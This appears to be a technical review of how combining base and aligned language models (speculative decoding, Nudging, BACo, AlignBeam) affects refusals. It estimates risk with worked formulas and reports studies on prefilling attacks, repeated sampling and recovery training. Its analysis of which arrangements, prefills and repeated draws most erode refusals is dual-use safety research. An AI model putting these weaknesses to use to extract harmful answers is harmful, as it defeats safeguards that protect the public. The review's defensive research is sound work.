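The exact rule rejects many draft tokens that would have been good enough, so developers have proposed looser rules that accept more of them. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including BiLD and MARS. BiLD continues with the draft model while it is confident and otherwise goes back to the larger model. MARS accepts a draft token if it is consistent with the larger model's scores.

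The earlier example shows how much a looser rule can change. In each row of the table, the base model drafts the first token.

| Rule | Probability of the refusing token |
|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.95 |
| Exact acceptance, but replacements drawn from p | 0.9125 |
| Exact rule applied to the average of p and q | 0.575 |
| Accept any token with p of at least 0.05 | 0.20 |

The second rule skips the calculation of p′ and draws replacements from the aligned model's ordinary distribution. The refusing token's probability is then 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.9125. This nearly doubles the answering token's probability, from 0.05 to 0.0875. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), this shortcut is widely used.

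The last two rules are invented, but they show how far the rules can be loosened. The third produces the same distribution as averaging. The fourth always accepts both possible tokens, so the aligned model checks the draft but never changes it, and the refusal probability falls to the base model's.

Xia, Ribar and Balanca (2026), in *A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding*, compared looser rules of this kind. They describe each rule as replacing p, at one or more steps, with another distribution that can depend on both models. A setting controls how far this distribution lies from p. A looser rule can change the aligned model's output distribution, so developers have to test the model's abilities again, which the exact rule doesn't require. Xia and colleagues warn that for a general-purpose model, the burden of testing may outweigh the benefit of the extra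 speed. They also found that many looser rules work well only if the draft model is itself a good language model. Their experiments used reasoning tests, which don't measure what happens to refusals.

Looser rules can also make responses longer than the exact rule does, as *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) found across different methods. Writing the extra tokens uses up some of the time saved on each token.

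Kadadekar also tested a looser rule called typical acceptance and found no significant change in safety. But at temperature zero, this rule also accepts almost nothing except the aligned model's own choice. Kadadekar argues that a draft model can affect the output only if it proposes a different token from the aligned model's and the rule is loose enough to accept it. The concern is therefore greatest with sampling, which the experiment did not cover. Anyone who wants varied responses would use sampling, and a base model that seldom refuses would differ from the aligned model at the very start of the response to most harmful requests.

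## How a refusal is lost or kept when two models take turns

When the base model is uncertain about the next word, Nudging has the aligned model write it, while BACo's probability rule has the base model write it. The base model is uncertain at most of the positions that alignment training changed, so BACo's rule probably lets it write many of the words that make a response a refusal. This is an inference, because *Nudging* reports the pattern for school mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended instructions, but not separately for harmful requests.

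### The word after "I"

Suppose a system receives a harmful request and the aligned model writes the first word, as BACo requires. It writes "I", which can begin either a refusal or an answer. The base model might well have written the same word. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that "I" was the base model Olmo-3-7B's most likely opening on unsafe requests.

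The second word determines whether the response refuses or answers. In this invented example, the aligned model gives a total probability of 0.98 to words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot". Both rules use a threshold of 0.3, and both systems sample their words.

| Base model's prediction after "I" | Chance of refusing under Nudging | Chance of refusing under BACo's probability rule |
|---|---|---|
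| Uncertain: top word 0.25, refusing words 0.30 in total | 0.98 (aligned model writes) | 0.30 (base model writes) |
| Confident of an answer: top word 0.70, refusing words 0.10 | 0.10 (base model writes) | 0.98 (aligned model writes) |
| Confident of a refusal: top word 0.80, refusing words 0.90 | 0.90 (base model writes) | 0.98 (aligned model writes) |

When the base model is unsure how to begin an answer, BACo's rule loses more than two-thirds of the refusals that Nudging keeps. But Nudging does worse than BACo if the base model is confident. Which rule is safer therefore depends on the base model's confidence at that point, which general statistics on uncertainty don't establish for harmful requests.

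A harmless failure in *Nudging* shows that a single word from the aligned model does not guarantee that the base model will continue as intended. The researchers asked for a sentence of praise in which every word began with Y. Working alone, the small aligned Gemma-2 model broke the Y rule but did praise the user, with a sentence that began "You are truly exceptional". When the same model nudged the large base model, the whole response was "You are a helpful assistant", copied from the prompt. The researchers explain that the aligned model supplied a word such as "You" and the base model then continued in the wrong direction.

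Wang and colleagues also describe routing rules that use the aligned model's confidence. One lets the base model write only if the aligned model's highest probability is below a threshold. If the aligned model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.90, the aligned model writes the word, however uncertain the base model is. This rule should protect refusals fairly well, because an aligned model is usually confident when it begins one. Wang and colleagues found such rules less effective for their purpose, because the aligned model's confidence was a less distinctive signal.

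Another rule divides the base model's highest probability by the aligned model's, and lets the base model write if the ratio is below a threshold. With the uncertain base model in the table, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.90 = 0.28, so at a threshold of 0.5 the base model would write the deciding word. This rule looks the most dangerous of these for refusals because it selects the positions where the aligned model is confident and the base model is not.

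Under the function-word rule, the aligned model would keep "cannot" if the software treats auxiliary verbs as function words. But "apologize" is a content word, so the base model could replace it with one of its own.

### Keeping two, five or fifty tokens

A system could also reserve more of the opening for the aligned model. Qi and colleagues measured how often the base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful responses when given refusal openings, and those rates allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The estimate assumes that the base model writes everything after the reserved part, which is a worse case than any real router would produce. It also assumes that half of all responses that don't begin with a refusal are harmful.

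| Aligned model writes | Chance that a refusal begins | Harm after a refusal has begun | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.30 | 16.4% | 0.399 |
| Two tokens, such as "I cannot" | 0.98 | 16.4% | 0.171 |
| About five tokens, such as "I cannot fulfill" | 0.98 | 5.4% | 0.063 |
| Fifty tokens | 0.98 | 0% (assumed) | 0.010 |

The aligned model's second token reduces the risk most because the base model no longer chooses the word that decides whether the response is a refusal. The next few tokens make the base model less likely to abandon the refusal. After fifty tokens, a refusal has usually been complete for at least a sentence, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the aligned model's own failures.

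The word that determines whether the response is a refusal may also come after the second word. An aligned model might first restate the request or express sympathy, in which case reserving the first five tokens for it would protect only that preamble. Reserving fifty would cover most such cases, but not those where a model reasons at length before refusing or complying.

An experiment on mathematics suggests that an inserted word has less effect after the opening of a response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues inserted a word associated with careful reasoning in Olmo-3-7B at the start of different paragraphs. In the first or second paragraph, the word raised accuracy from 38 per cent to about 70 per cent. In the third to sixth paragraphs, accuracy was between 23 and 30 per cent, lower than without the word. The text already written seems to have influenced the model more than the new word did.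 Refusals may behave the same way, but the experiment didn't test them.

With its best router, BACo used the base model most and switched between models most often at the start of a response, which is roughly the opposite of reserving the opening for the aligned model. Both the base model's share of the text and the frequency of switching fell as the response went on. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in all three tasks they tested, which were following instructions, conversation and creative writing. They suggest this happens because the models' predictions become more confident as the text grows. The pattern is useful in a story because the early words introduce the characters and the later ones have to stay consistent with them. In a response to a harmful request, it would give the base model most influence where the refusal normally begins.

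The tasks were open-ended, so the base model could write a different share of the response to a harmful request. Wang and colleagues also propose thresholds that change with position, because lists need variety throughout. Such a threshold could also keep the base model from writing the opening.

### A simple model of the risk

Four quantities give a rough estimate of how often a shared response ends in harm:

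P(harm) = [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)e]c

Here a is the chance that the base model writes the deciding word, and b is the chance that it refuses there. The aligned model fails to refuse with probability e, and a response that opens without a refusal ends in harm with probability c. With a = 0.6, b = 0.3, e = 0.02 and c = 0.5,

P(harm) = [0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.02] × 0.5 = 0.428 × 0.5 = 0.214

The aligned model alone would have a = 0 and a risk of 0.010, so sharing the response makes harm about 21 times as likely. Almost all of the increase comes from the base model's term. Changing one value at a time shows what matters most:

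| Change | P(harm) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.214 |
| Base model writes the deciding word one time in ten (a = 0.1) | 0.044 |
| Base model refuses 97.5 per cent of the time (b = 0.975) | 0.012 |
| Aligned model never fails (e = 0) | 0.210 |
| Non-refusing openings seldom end in harm (c = 0.05) | 0.021 |

To keep more refusals, developers would have to change the router, choose a base model that refuses more often, or train the aligned model to recover after the base model starts to comply, since improving the aligned model's own refusals would hardly help.

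### How well the values are known

The value of a is the least certain. Wang and colleagues plot the base model's share at each position, but they average it over ordinary requests. The share at the deciding word of a harmful request may be higher or lower.

Researchers have measured b many times, with results from below 20 per cent to above 90. For Olmo-3-7B, Wang, Dravid and colleagues found a refusal rate of 56.3 per cent on 200 unsafe requests. But these rates describe a base model that writes its own first word. If the aligned model has already written "I", a refusal probably becomes more likely. Suppose a base model refuses 30 per cent of the time, and that 80 per cent of its refusals but only 20 per cent of its other responses begin with "I". Given that word, its chance of refusing is

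(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

With b = 0.63, the estimated risk falls from 0.214 to 0.115, so the aligned model's first word may give some protection even though it doesn't determine whether the response refuses or complies.

The available figures for e describe finished responses, so they correspond to e × c. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four aligned models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied in 5.9 per cent of responses and gave partial help in another 10.9 per cent. The example's value of 1 per cent is optimistic for that model, though Llama-2-7B-Chat did even better than that in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Sampling settings matter too. Wang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9. If the aligned model gives "cannot"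 a probability of 0.95, this setting removes every alternative, so the model can't fail at that word.

The value of 0.5 for c is within the range of 42.1 to 57.0 per cent that Qi and colleagues found when Llama-2-7B-Chat continued the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The true value could be lower, because a single non-refusing word is a weaker push than five tokens of a harmful answer, or higher, because newer models have much higher rates. When Olmo-3-7B wrote the whole response, a judge program labelled 62 per cent of its non-refusals harmful. That share ranged from about zero to 89 per cent depending on the opening the model was given, so c also depends on which non-refusing opening the model writes.

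In some models, the punctuation and white space around an opening word could also affect refusals as much as the word itself. Wang, Dravid and colleagues compared two openings that used the same word and differed only in punctuation and white space. Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses to 42.4 per cent of unsafe requests with one version and to 0.2 per cent with the other. The version that made Olmo safer made two Qwen base models refuse less often. BACo's punctuation rule leaves many such tokens to the aligned model, but whether this protects refusals would depend on the base model that continues from them.

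The formula also treats a and b as unrelated, and a router that depends on the base model's confidence links them. Imagine two equally common kinds of harmful request. On one kind, the base model is confident and refuses 95 per cent of the time. On the other, it is uncertain and refuses 30 per cent of the time. Averaged over both kinds, b is 0.625 and a is 0.5, and the formula gives a risk of 0.099. But BACo's probability rule brings in the base model only on the uncertain kind, so the actual risk is

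½ × (0.7 × 0.5) + ½ × (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.180

Nudging would use the base model only on the confident kind, for a risk of

½ × (0.05 × 0.5) + ½ × (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.0175

The risk from the same two models therefore varies tenfold depending on the router. A base model's average refusal rate can be misleading if the router mainly sends that model the requests it is least likely to refuse.

### Drawing many responses

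Wang and colleagues drew ten responses per request, but someone looking for harmful help needs only one of them to comply. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among n independent ones is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten responses, a 2 per cent risk per response becomes 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. In the example, the aligned model's risk rises from 1 per cent to 9.6 per cent, and the shared system's rises from 21.4 per cent to 91 per cent.

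For a single request, these figures are right as long as the software draws each response separately. They can be far too high for an average over many requests, because the risk may be concentrated in a few of them. An average of 2 per cent could mean that 2 per cent of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Ten attempts at each request would then still succeed on only 2 per cent of them. If instead a tenth of the requests each have a 20 per cent risk, ten attempts succeed on

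0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.089

or 8.9 per cent of all requests.

Larsen's results show this kind of concentration. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once in 20 attempts for 18 to 28 per cent of requests. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89.3 per cent of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed. None of the requests about self-harm were that unstable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also estimate a separate probability for each request. They found that the largest probabilities rise predictably as developers try more requests, so a small test tends to miss the worst cases.

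Even an aligned model working alone seldom has zero risk of producing a harmful response. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some requests produced one only after 10,000 or more attempts, and ordinary rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

If a base model writes the deciding word, many requests that the aligned model always refuses would probably have a moderate chance of being answered on each attempt. If so, the simple formula would describe the shared system better than the aligned model, and repeated sampling would weaken the shared system more than the aligned model. A test that draws one response per request would not reveal this.

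### Refusals that one model begins and the other abandons

So far, the formula treats every refusal that begins as safe. If d is the chance that a response turns harmful after a refusal has begun, the added risk is

[1 − a(1 − b) − (1 − a)e] × d

In the example, the part in brackets is 1 − 0.428 = 0.572. The highest available value for d is 16.4 per cent, which Qi and colleagues measured when the base Llama-2 continued from "I cannot". Using that value adds 0.094 and brings the total risk to 0.308. The base model wrote everything after the opening in that experiment, so d should be lower when the aligned model writes some of the later words.

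Both aligned models in the same experiment had a harmfulness rate of zero after every refusal opening that the researchers supplied. The main danger is therefore a refusal that the aligned model begins and the base model continues.

BACo's probability rule may also bring in the base model at the wrong moments. In the middle of a stock phrase, the base model can easily predict the next word, so the aligned model writes it. At the start of the next sentence, many words are plausible, so the base model writes. A refusal could naturally change direction there, with a word such as "However". Nudging would give the aligned model these uncertain sentence starts and leave the predictable words to the base model. This contrast is inferred from the two rules and from how sentences usually work, and it remains untested.

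BACo's rule about endings could give the base model more chances to turn a refusal into an answer, because it stops the base model from ending the refusal early unless the aligned model would most probably end there too. Aligned models' refusals can be long, and Qi and colleagues print one by Llama-2-7B-Chat that runs to 325 tokens. If the base model wrote 100 words of such a refusal, and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of turning it into an answer, the refusal would fail 18 per cent of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). The real chance per word is unknown and probably falls as the refusal becomes more established.

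A base model that reliably continues refusals will probably also continue an aligned model's mistaken refusal of a harmless request. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues started Olmo-3-7B's responses with an apology, it refused 99.4 per cent of unsafe requests, but it also refused 89.1 per cent of safe ones, up from 5.5 per cent.

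## Safety measured in systems that combine the two models

The risk estimates above rely mostly on measurements of models working alone. A few studies have measured the safety of combined systems. In most of these systems, the aligned model writes the opening or strongly influences it, so the results show how much protection an aligned opening gives. They are much less informative about systems in which the base model writes the words that determine whether the response is a refusal or an answer.

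### An aligned model in the first six tokens

Chawla and colleagues designed AlignBeam, released in June 2026, for models that have become less safe after extra training in a field such as medicine or finance. They also tested it on ordinary base models. A small aligned model, usually Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, influences the first few tokens of the response, normally six, and the other model writes the rest.

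1. Both models read the request and compute probabilities for the next token.
2. The software takes the aligned model's 50 most probable tokens and finds the matching tokens in the weaker model's vocabulary. Each match gets the blended probability α × P_aligned + (1 − α) × P_weaker, where α is normally 0.5.
3. The three tokens with the highest blended probabilities each start a separate response.
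4. The software extends each response with the most probable blended token until it has N tokens.
5. The weaker model completes all three responses alone.
6. A judge program rates them for harm, and the software returns the safest.

The second step also excludes from the opening any token outside the aligned model's top 50, even if the weaker model assigns it a high probability.

The table gives the share of responses to harmful requests that each test set's own judge rated harmless. In the two middle columns, the base model Llama-3.1-8B wrote everything after the sixth token.

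| Test set | Base Llama alone | With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench, standard | 49.1% | 91.6% | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 53.2% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9% | 74.3% | 85.9% | 83.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5% | 30.1% | not reported | 62.2% |

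When its own aligned version helped write the opening of the response, the base model was about as safe as the aligned version alone on all four test sets with figures for both. This is strong evidence that, for openly harmful requests, a few early tokens from an aligned model can give a combined system most of that model's safety.

WildJailbreak, whose requests hide the harm in longer text, is the exception. Combined with Qwen, the base model gave harmless responses less than half as often as the aligned Llama. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the harm in these cases comes after the mixed tokens. The small Qwen model may also have failed to detect the hidden harm, in which case it would not have contributed a refusal.

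### How many tokens are enough

Chawla and colleagues varied N for the base Llama to find out how long the aligned model's influence must last. They used Qwen as the aligned model and raised α to 0.85, then counted the responses that contained a stock refusal phrase. The last column gives the same count for OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Mixed steps | AdvBench | HarmBench, standard | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) |
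|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17.5% | 13.8% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Priming only | 30.4% | 17.4% | 18.6% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 60.0% | 22.7% |
| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 81.4% | 62.1% | 23.2% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% | 68.2% | 32.4% |

Three mixed steps produced most of the gain. Increasing the number of mixed steps from 6 to 20 added less than four points on AdvBench and nothing on HarmBench, but refusals of harmless requests rose by almost ten points.

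Priming means choosing the tokens that start the three responses. If it worked in this test as it does in the published algorithm, the aligned model influenced only the first token, which was far from enough to keep the responses safe. This fits the earlier example in which the aligned model writes "I" and the next word determines the outcome. BACo guarantees only that the aligned model writes the first word, so it could have the same weakness.

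The aligned model doesn't need much weight in the mixture. With six mixed steps, AdvBench refusals were 94.4 per cent at an α of 0.5 and still 81.0 per cent at 0.25. A likely reason is that a base model spreads its probability over many openings. Suppose the aligned model gives a refusing token 0.95, while the base model gives it 0.05 and its own favourite 0.25. At an α of 0.25, the refusing token's blended probability is

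0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.275

The base model's most likely token gets a probability of about 0.19, so the refusing token ranks highest and the software selects it. But a system that sampled from the same mixture would select it only 27.5 per cent of the time. Methods designed to produce variety do sample, so AlignBeam's results at low weights would probably not apply to them.

### What the search and the judge contribute

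AlignBeam also uses beam search, developing several candidate responses in parallel, and has a judge choose among them. To see how much this adds, Chawla and colleagues replaced the aligned Qwen model in the mixture with its base version and kept everything else the same. Refusals fell from 94.4 to 69.4 per cent on AdvBench and from 79.6 to 52.1 per cent on the standard HarmBench requests. The base Llama alone refuses 17.5 and 15.0 per cent of these requests, so more than half of the gain remained without an aligned model in the mixture. They conclude that beam search and alignment each supply roughly half of the gain.

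The experiment does not isolate the effect of the search. The system still mixed a second base model into the opening, and other Qwen base models refuse many openly harmful requests on their own. The judge was also still an aligned model.

Two other results suggest that the search and the judge matter less than this conclusion implies. With priming alone, the system refused only 30.4 per cent of AdvBench requests, even though it also wrote three responses and used the judge to choose among them. The judge mainly prevented unnecessary refusals, and removing it from the standard system raised refusals on AdvBench from 94.4 to 97.9 per cent.

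Much of the half attributed to beam search therefore probably came from the Qwen base model's own refusals. If so, a base model that tends to refuse can partly protect another that doesn't, which supports the earlier estimate that the choice of base model matters a lot.

### A refusal followed by an answer

With six mixed tokens, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions in mathematics, began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to its training, which included nothing about what should follow a refusal. Raising N, the number of mixed tokens, to 20 made the problem much less common but did not remove it. At that setting, 80.6 per cent of the model's AdvBench responses contained a refusal phrase, up from 11.2 per cent for the model alone, and the judge rated 91.3 per cent harmless.

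This is a direct example of a refusal that one model starts and another does not continue, although the second model had some instruction training and so was not a pure base model. The number of tokens to reserve therefore depends on which model takes over.

One of AlignBeam's rules may hide the same failure in other models. If the opening contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot", the weaker model can add only N + 20 tokens, or 26 in the usual setting. Chawla and colleagues added this limit because base models tend to continue refusals with invented material, but the limit also leaves the base model little room to reverse the refusal.

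The test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more reassuring on this point. The judge rated almost all of those AdvBench responses harmless, even though few contained a listed refusal phrase. If the limit uses the same list, it rarely applied to them. However, all responses in these safety tests stopped at 150 tokens, so the results would not show any later change in a response.

### The rise in over-refusal

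When combined with Qwen, the base Llama also refused more harmless requests. Its refusal rate rose from 11.0 to 22.3 per cent on OR-Bench-Hard and from 10.0 to 26.0 per cent on the harmless part of JailbreakBench. On XSTest, a set of requests that sound alarming, refusals rose from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent. Some of the XSTest refusals may be correct, because the set also contains harmful requests and the figure seems to cover all of it. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless treat the whole rise as over-refusal.

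The extra refusals seem to come mainly from the aligned model itself. Changing its weight in the mixture hardly affected the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, but using a different aligned model changed it. When the researchers paired the base model Qwen2.5-7B with each of two aligned Qwen models, the smaller aligned model was worse in both respects.

| Aligned model | Refuses harmful requests (HarmBench, standard) | Refuses harmless requests (OR-Bench-Hard) |
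|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 62.8% |

Mixing in an aligned model can also make a better-aligned one less safe. When Chawla and colleagues mixed the small Qwen model into the openings of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already aligned, the share of harmless responses on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2 to 52.0 per cent.

A comparison system used LlamaGuard, a separate safety filter, to screen requests to the base Llama. It refused 99.4 per cent of AdvBench requests and 34.5 per cent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The filter stopped more harmful requests than AlignBeam but also refused more harmless ones.

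The over-refusal rate is least certain for the most successful pairing, the base Llama with its own aligned version. The measured rate on OR-Bench-Hard was only 14.0 per cent, but the phrase list missed nearly all of this system's refusals on AdvBench.

### Nudging's safety scores

Nudging has the aligned model write whole words instead of blending probabilities. *Nudging* reports a safety test on the harmful requests in just-eval-instruct, a collection of everyday and safety-related instructions. GPT-4o scored each response from 1, for promoting harm or giving dangerous instructions, to 5, for not going along with the malicious intent at all. The nudged systems were much safer than the base models alone and about as safe as the aligned models.

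An average score can stay high despite occasional failures. If 95 responses out of 100 score 5 and the other five score 1, the average is still 4.8. The systems also chose the most probable token at every step, so the test does not measure how often a harmful response would appear if several were sampled.

The aligned model probably wrote most of the openings. In this test, it took over whenever the base model's highest probability was below 0.4, or below 0.5 in the OLMo family. In the paper's main example, the base model is uncertain at the start. If the aligned model takes over at that point and finishes its refusal within 16 tokens, it writes the entire refusal.

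This account of the openings is an inference from the rules. The published figures for how much each model wrote cover whole responses to all kinds of instructions. In the Llama-2 family, the aligned model wrote 15.7 per cent. The base model would have written the first word wherever it was confident, so some of the safe responses may have begun with a word from the base model.

The prompt may also have made the systems safer. Every model was given "You are a helpful assistant" before the request, and a similar description greatly increased refusals in the informal test of Pythia. But even with this prompt, the base models in this experiment were much less safe than the nudged systems, so the prompt can't account for the whole effect.

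The researchers also provided indirect evidence about over-refusal by comparing Nudging with a prompt of instructions and example exchanges developed by Lin and colleagues. The prompt made the base version of OLMo treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them. It scored 3.1 per cent on a test of common sense, while nudged OLMo scored 68.5 per cent. Nudged OLMo therefore could not have been refusing most ordinary questions, but it could still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

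### Switch Generation and merged predictions

Feng and colleagues included one safety-related test, CocoNot, among their 18 tasks. It contains requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some are harmful, but others are incomplete, rest on a false assumption, or ask for something the model can't do. A response earns credit if it matches a set of text patterns for not complying. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a model could score badly without giving harmful help.

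All the systems in the table used Llama-3.1-8B and its trained versions. The fine-tuned version learned from example responses, and the aligned version then went through further training.

| System | CocoNot score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 11.9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 64.0 |
| Aligned model | 53.1 |
| Three models' predictions merged at each token | 16.7 |
| Proxy tuning | 7.3 |
| Models' weights averaged into one model | 66.0 |

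Switch Generation scored significantly higher than the alternatives on CocoNot (p < 0.01). If those alternatives included the averaged weights, its score should be above 66.0. It evidently did well even with a base model taking part. But the aligned model wrote the first 50 tokens, and by then a model has usually declined or complied.

The switcher had also been trained on CocoNot requests, where responses scored higher if they didn't comply. Feng and colleagues warn that including base models "might override the safety guardrails of aligned language models".

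Merging the predictions did much worse. The merged system scored 16.7, although two of its three models were trained. Picking one of the three models at random for each response would have given an expected score of (11.9 + 64.0 + 53.1) / 3 = 43.0.

The merged system's low CocoNot score may partly reflect broken text that matched none of the expected patterns, rather than the base model's influence outweighing that of the other two. The system scored below all three of its component models on 8 of the 18 tasks. On questions about scientific papers, for example, it scored 10.5, while the base model scored 29.8 and the aligned model 60.6.

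The same problem probably affects proxy tuning, which exaggerates the difference between a better and a worse model. In this version, the combined score for each token was

best + (best − worst)

This should have moved the system further from the base model's behaviour, yet the system scored even lower than the base model on CocoNot. But in Chawla and colleagues' experiments, proxy tuning raised the base Qwen2.5-7B's share of harmless responses to the standard HarmBench requests from 47.3 to 88.6 per cent. The CocoNot result is therefore weak evidence that combining predictions is unsafe in general.

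### When the base model writes the deciding words

BACo is the most likely of these systems to let a base model write the words that decide whether a response is a refusal, because the base model's share is highest near the start and only the first word is guaranteed to come from the aligned model. Wang and colleagues tested BACo mainly on three open-ended tasks, with mathematics and verifiable instructions as a cross-check, and none of these tests measured refusals. Their impact statement describes BACo as a complement to safety alignment, designed for open-ended writing "rather than high-stakes or safety-critical domains".

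Wang and colleagues object to methods that train a model for diversity, because changing its output distribution can compromise safety. BACo does not change the weights, but it also changes the output distribution, so the same objection applies.

The closest measurement comes from AlignBeam with the aligned model's weight reduced to 0.10, which gives the base Llama most of the influence over the first six tokens. At this weight, the system refused 41.2 per cent of AdvBench requests, less than half the rate at equal weights, and 28.1 per cent of standard HarmBench requests, compared with 80.2 per cent at equal weights. Unlike BACo, the system still excluded every token outside the aligned model's top 50 and had a judge choose among three responses.

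AlignBeam also uses the models in the opposite order. The aligned model influences the opening and the base model finishes, so the test can't show whether an aligned model recovers after a base model has started to comply. Switch Generation has the same limitation because its first segment always comes from the aligned model. In Nudging, the base model may have written some of the openings, but the safety scores combine those responses with the rest.

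These experiments did not test the riskiest arrangement, in which a base model writes the words that decide whether the response is a refusal and an aligned model continues. The prefilling experiments come closest, because in them an aligned model continues an opening it did not write. But those openings came from harmful answers, whereas a base model would write a mix of refusals, confused text and the beginnings of real answers.

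## Training refusals to hold later in the response

If a base model has begun to comply with a harmful request, the response stays safe only if the aligned model recovers. Ordinary safety training seldom teaches recovery, but researchers have found several ways to add it. Most retrain the aligned model, and one makes it reassess the response at intervals. These methods have mostly worked well in tests where a single model writes everything after a harmful beginning, but in a shared response the aligned model may get few chances to recover.

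### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that ordinary training leaves out. Each consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Given the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, the model learns to write the refusal. The harmful answer often breaks off in the middle of a sentence.

The researchers made 256 of these examples. The aligned model wrote the refusals, and a version of it that no longer refused wrote the harmful answers. They also recorded the aligned model's responses to a set of harmless instructions, so that they could train it to keep giving them. The training minimises

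0.2 × average of [−ln P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × average of [−ln P(y′ | x′)]

where x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original response to it. The first term is large when the model considers the refusal unlikely. A refusal with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.1. Only the refusal's tokens count towards this term, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful text before them.

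Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100, so the model has to learn to refuse at any of these positions. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of switching to a refusal at each token gave a 39.5 per cent chance within 50 tokens. With a 5 per cent chance per token, that rises to 92.3 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

The table shows the share of harmful responses before and after recovery training, using the same 330 harmful instructions as before.

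| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer fixed in advance | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, nothing fixed | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request with adversarial text added | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training helped least against adversarial text, which a program had optimised to prevent refusals. This text stays in the request while the model writes, so it may still make a refusal less likely after the opening of the response.

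The training slightly reduced general quality. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. AlpacaEval doesn't measure over-refusal, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed Any-Depth Alignment, later tested two recovery-trained models for it. After the training, Gemma-2-9B refused 12.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding requests, down from 14.0 per cent before it, while Llama-2 refused harmless requests more often.

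The same researchers tested the recovery-trained Gemma after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused between 47.0 and 61.3 per cent of requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused almost none. The effect therefore extended well past the 100 tokens used in training, but refusals became less reliable further into the response.

Recovery may also be easy to lose. At a depth of 100 tokens, the trained Gemma refused about 90 per cent of requests, but after 50 steps of further training on ordinary instructions it refused only 10 per cent. Qi and colleagues, however, found that their recovery-trained Llama-2 kept its safety better than the original through harmless fine-tuning. The results may differ because the experiments used different models, or because the ability to refuse deep inside a harmful answer disappears sooner than the ability to refuse at the start.

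Qi and colleagues also designed the penalty on early tokens described earlier, which protects existing refusals during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the training signal for each token by

w = 2 / [1 + (P_new / P_original)^β]

If fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as likely, w is 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens, where β = 2, and 0.89 for later tokens, where β = 0.1. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent without the penalty and to 3.2 per cent with it, with little loss of summary quality. The loss was larger on school mathematics, where the penalty lowered accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent. This method preserves the aligned model's opening, so it helps little when a base model writes the opening.

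### Completing the training at later positions

Bach and colleagues, whose method appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, train against base-favored tokens, which the base model considers more likely than the aligned model does. They take harmful answers and find the 100 tokens at each position that the base model favours most strongly. The training then adds a penalty proportional to the square of the aligned model's score for each of these tokens. On school mathematics problems, the model also learns to imitate an artificial teacher, whose score for each token is

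1.2 × (aligned model's score) − 0.2 × (base model's score)

If the aligned model scores a token at 5 and the base model scores it at 3, the teacher's score is 5.4. The teacher therefore amplifies whatever alignment training changed.

When responses began with long harmful openings fixed in advance, completion training reduced the share of harmful responses to 0.5 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 14.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 16.4 per cent for Qwen-3-8B. The last two had started at 90 per cent or more. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct improved less, from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent. Scores on a broad test of knowledge changed by less than one point in all four models. Bach and colleagues also report that recovery training reduced the share for Llama-2 to 0.8 per cent, so the two methods work about equally well on that model.

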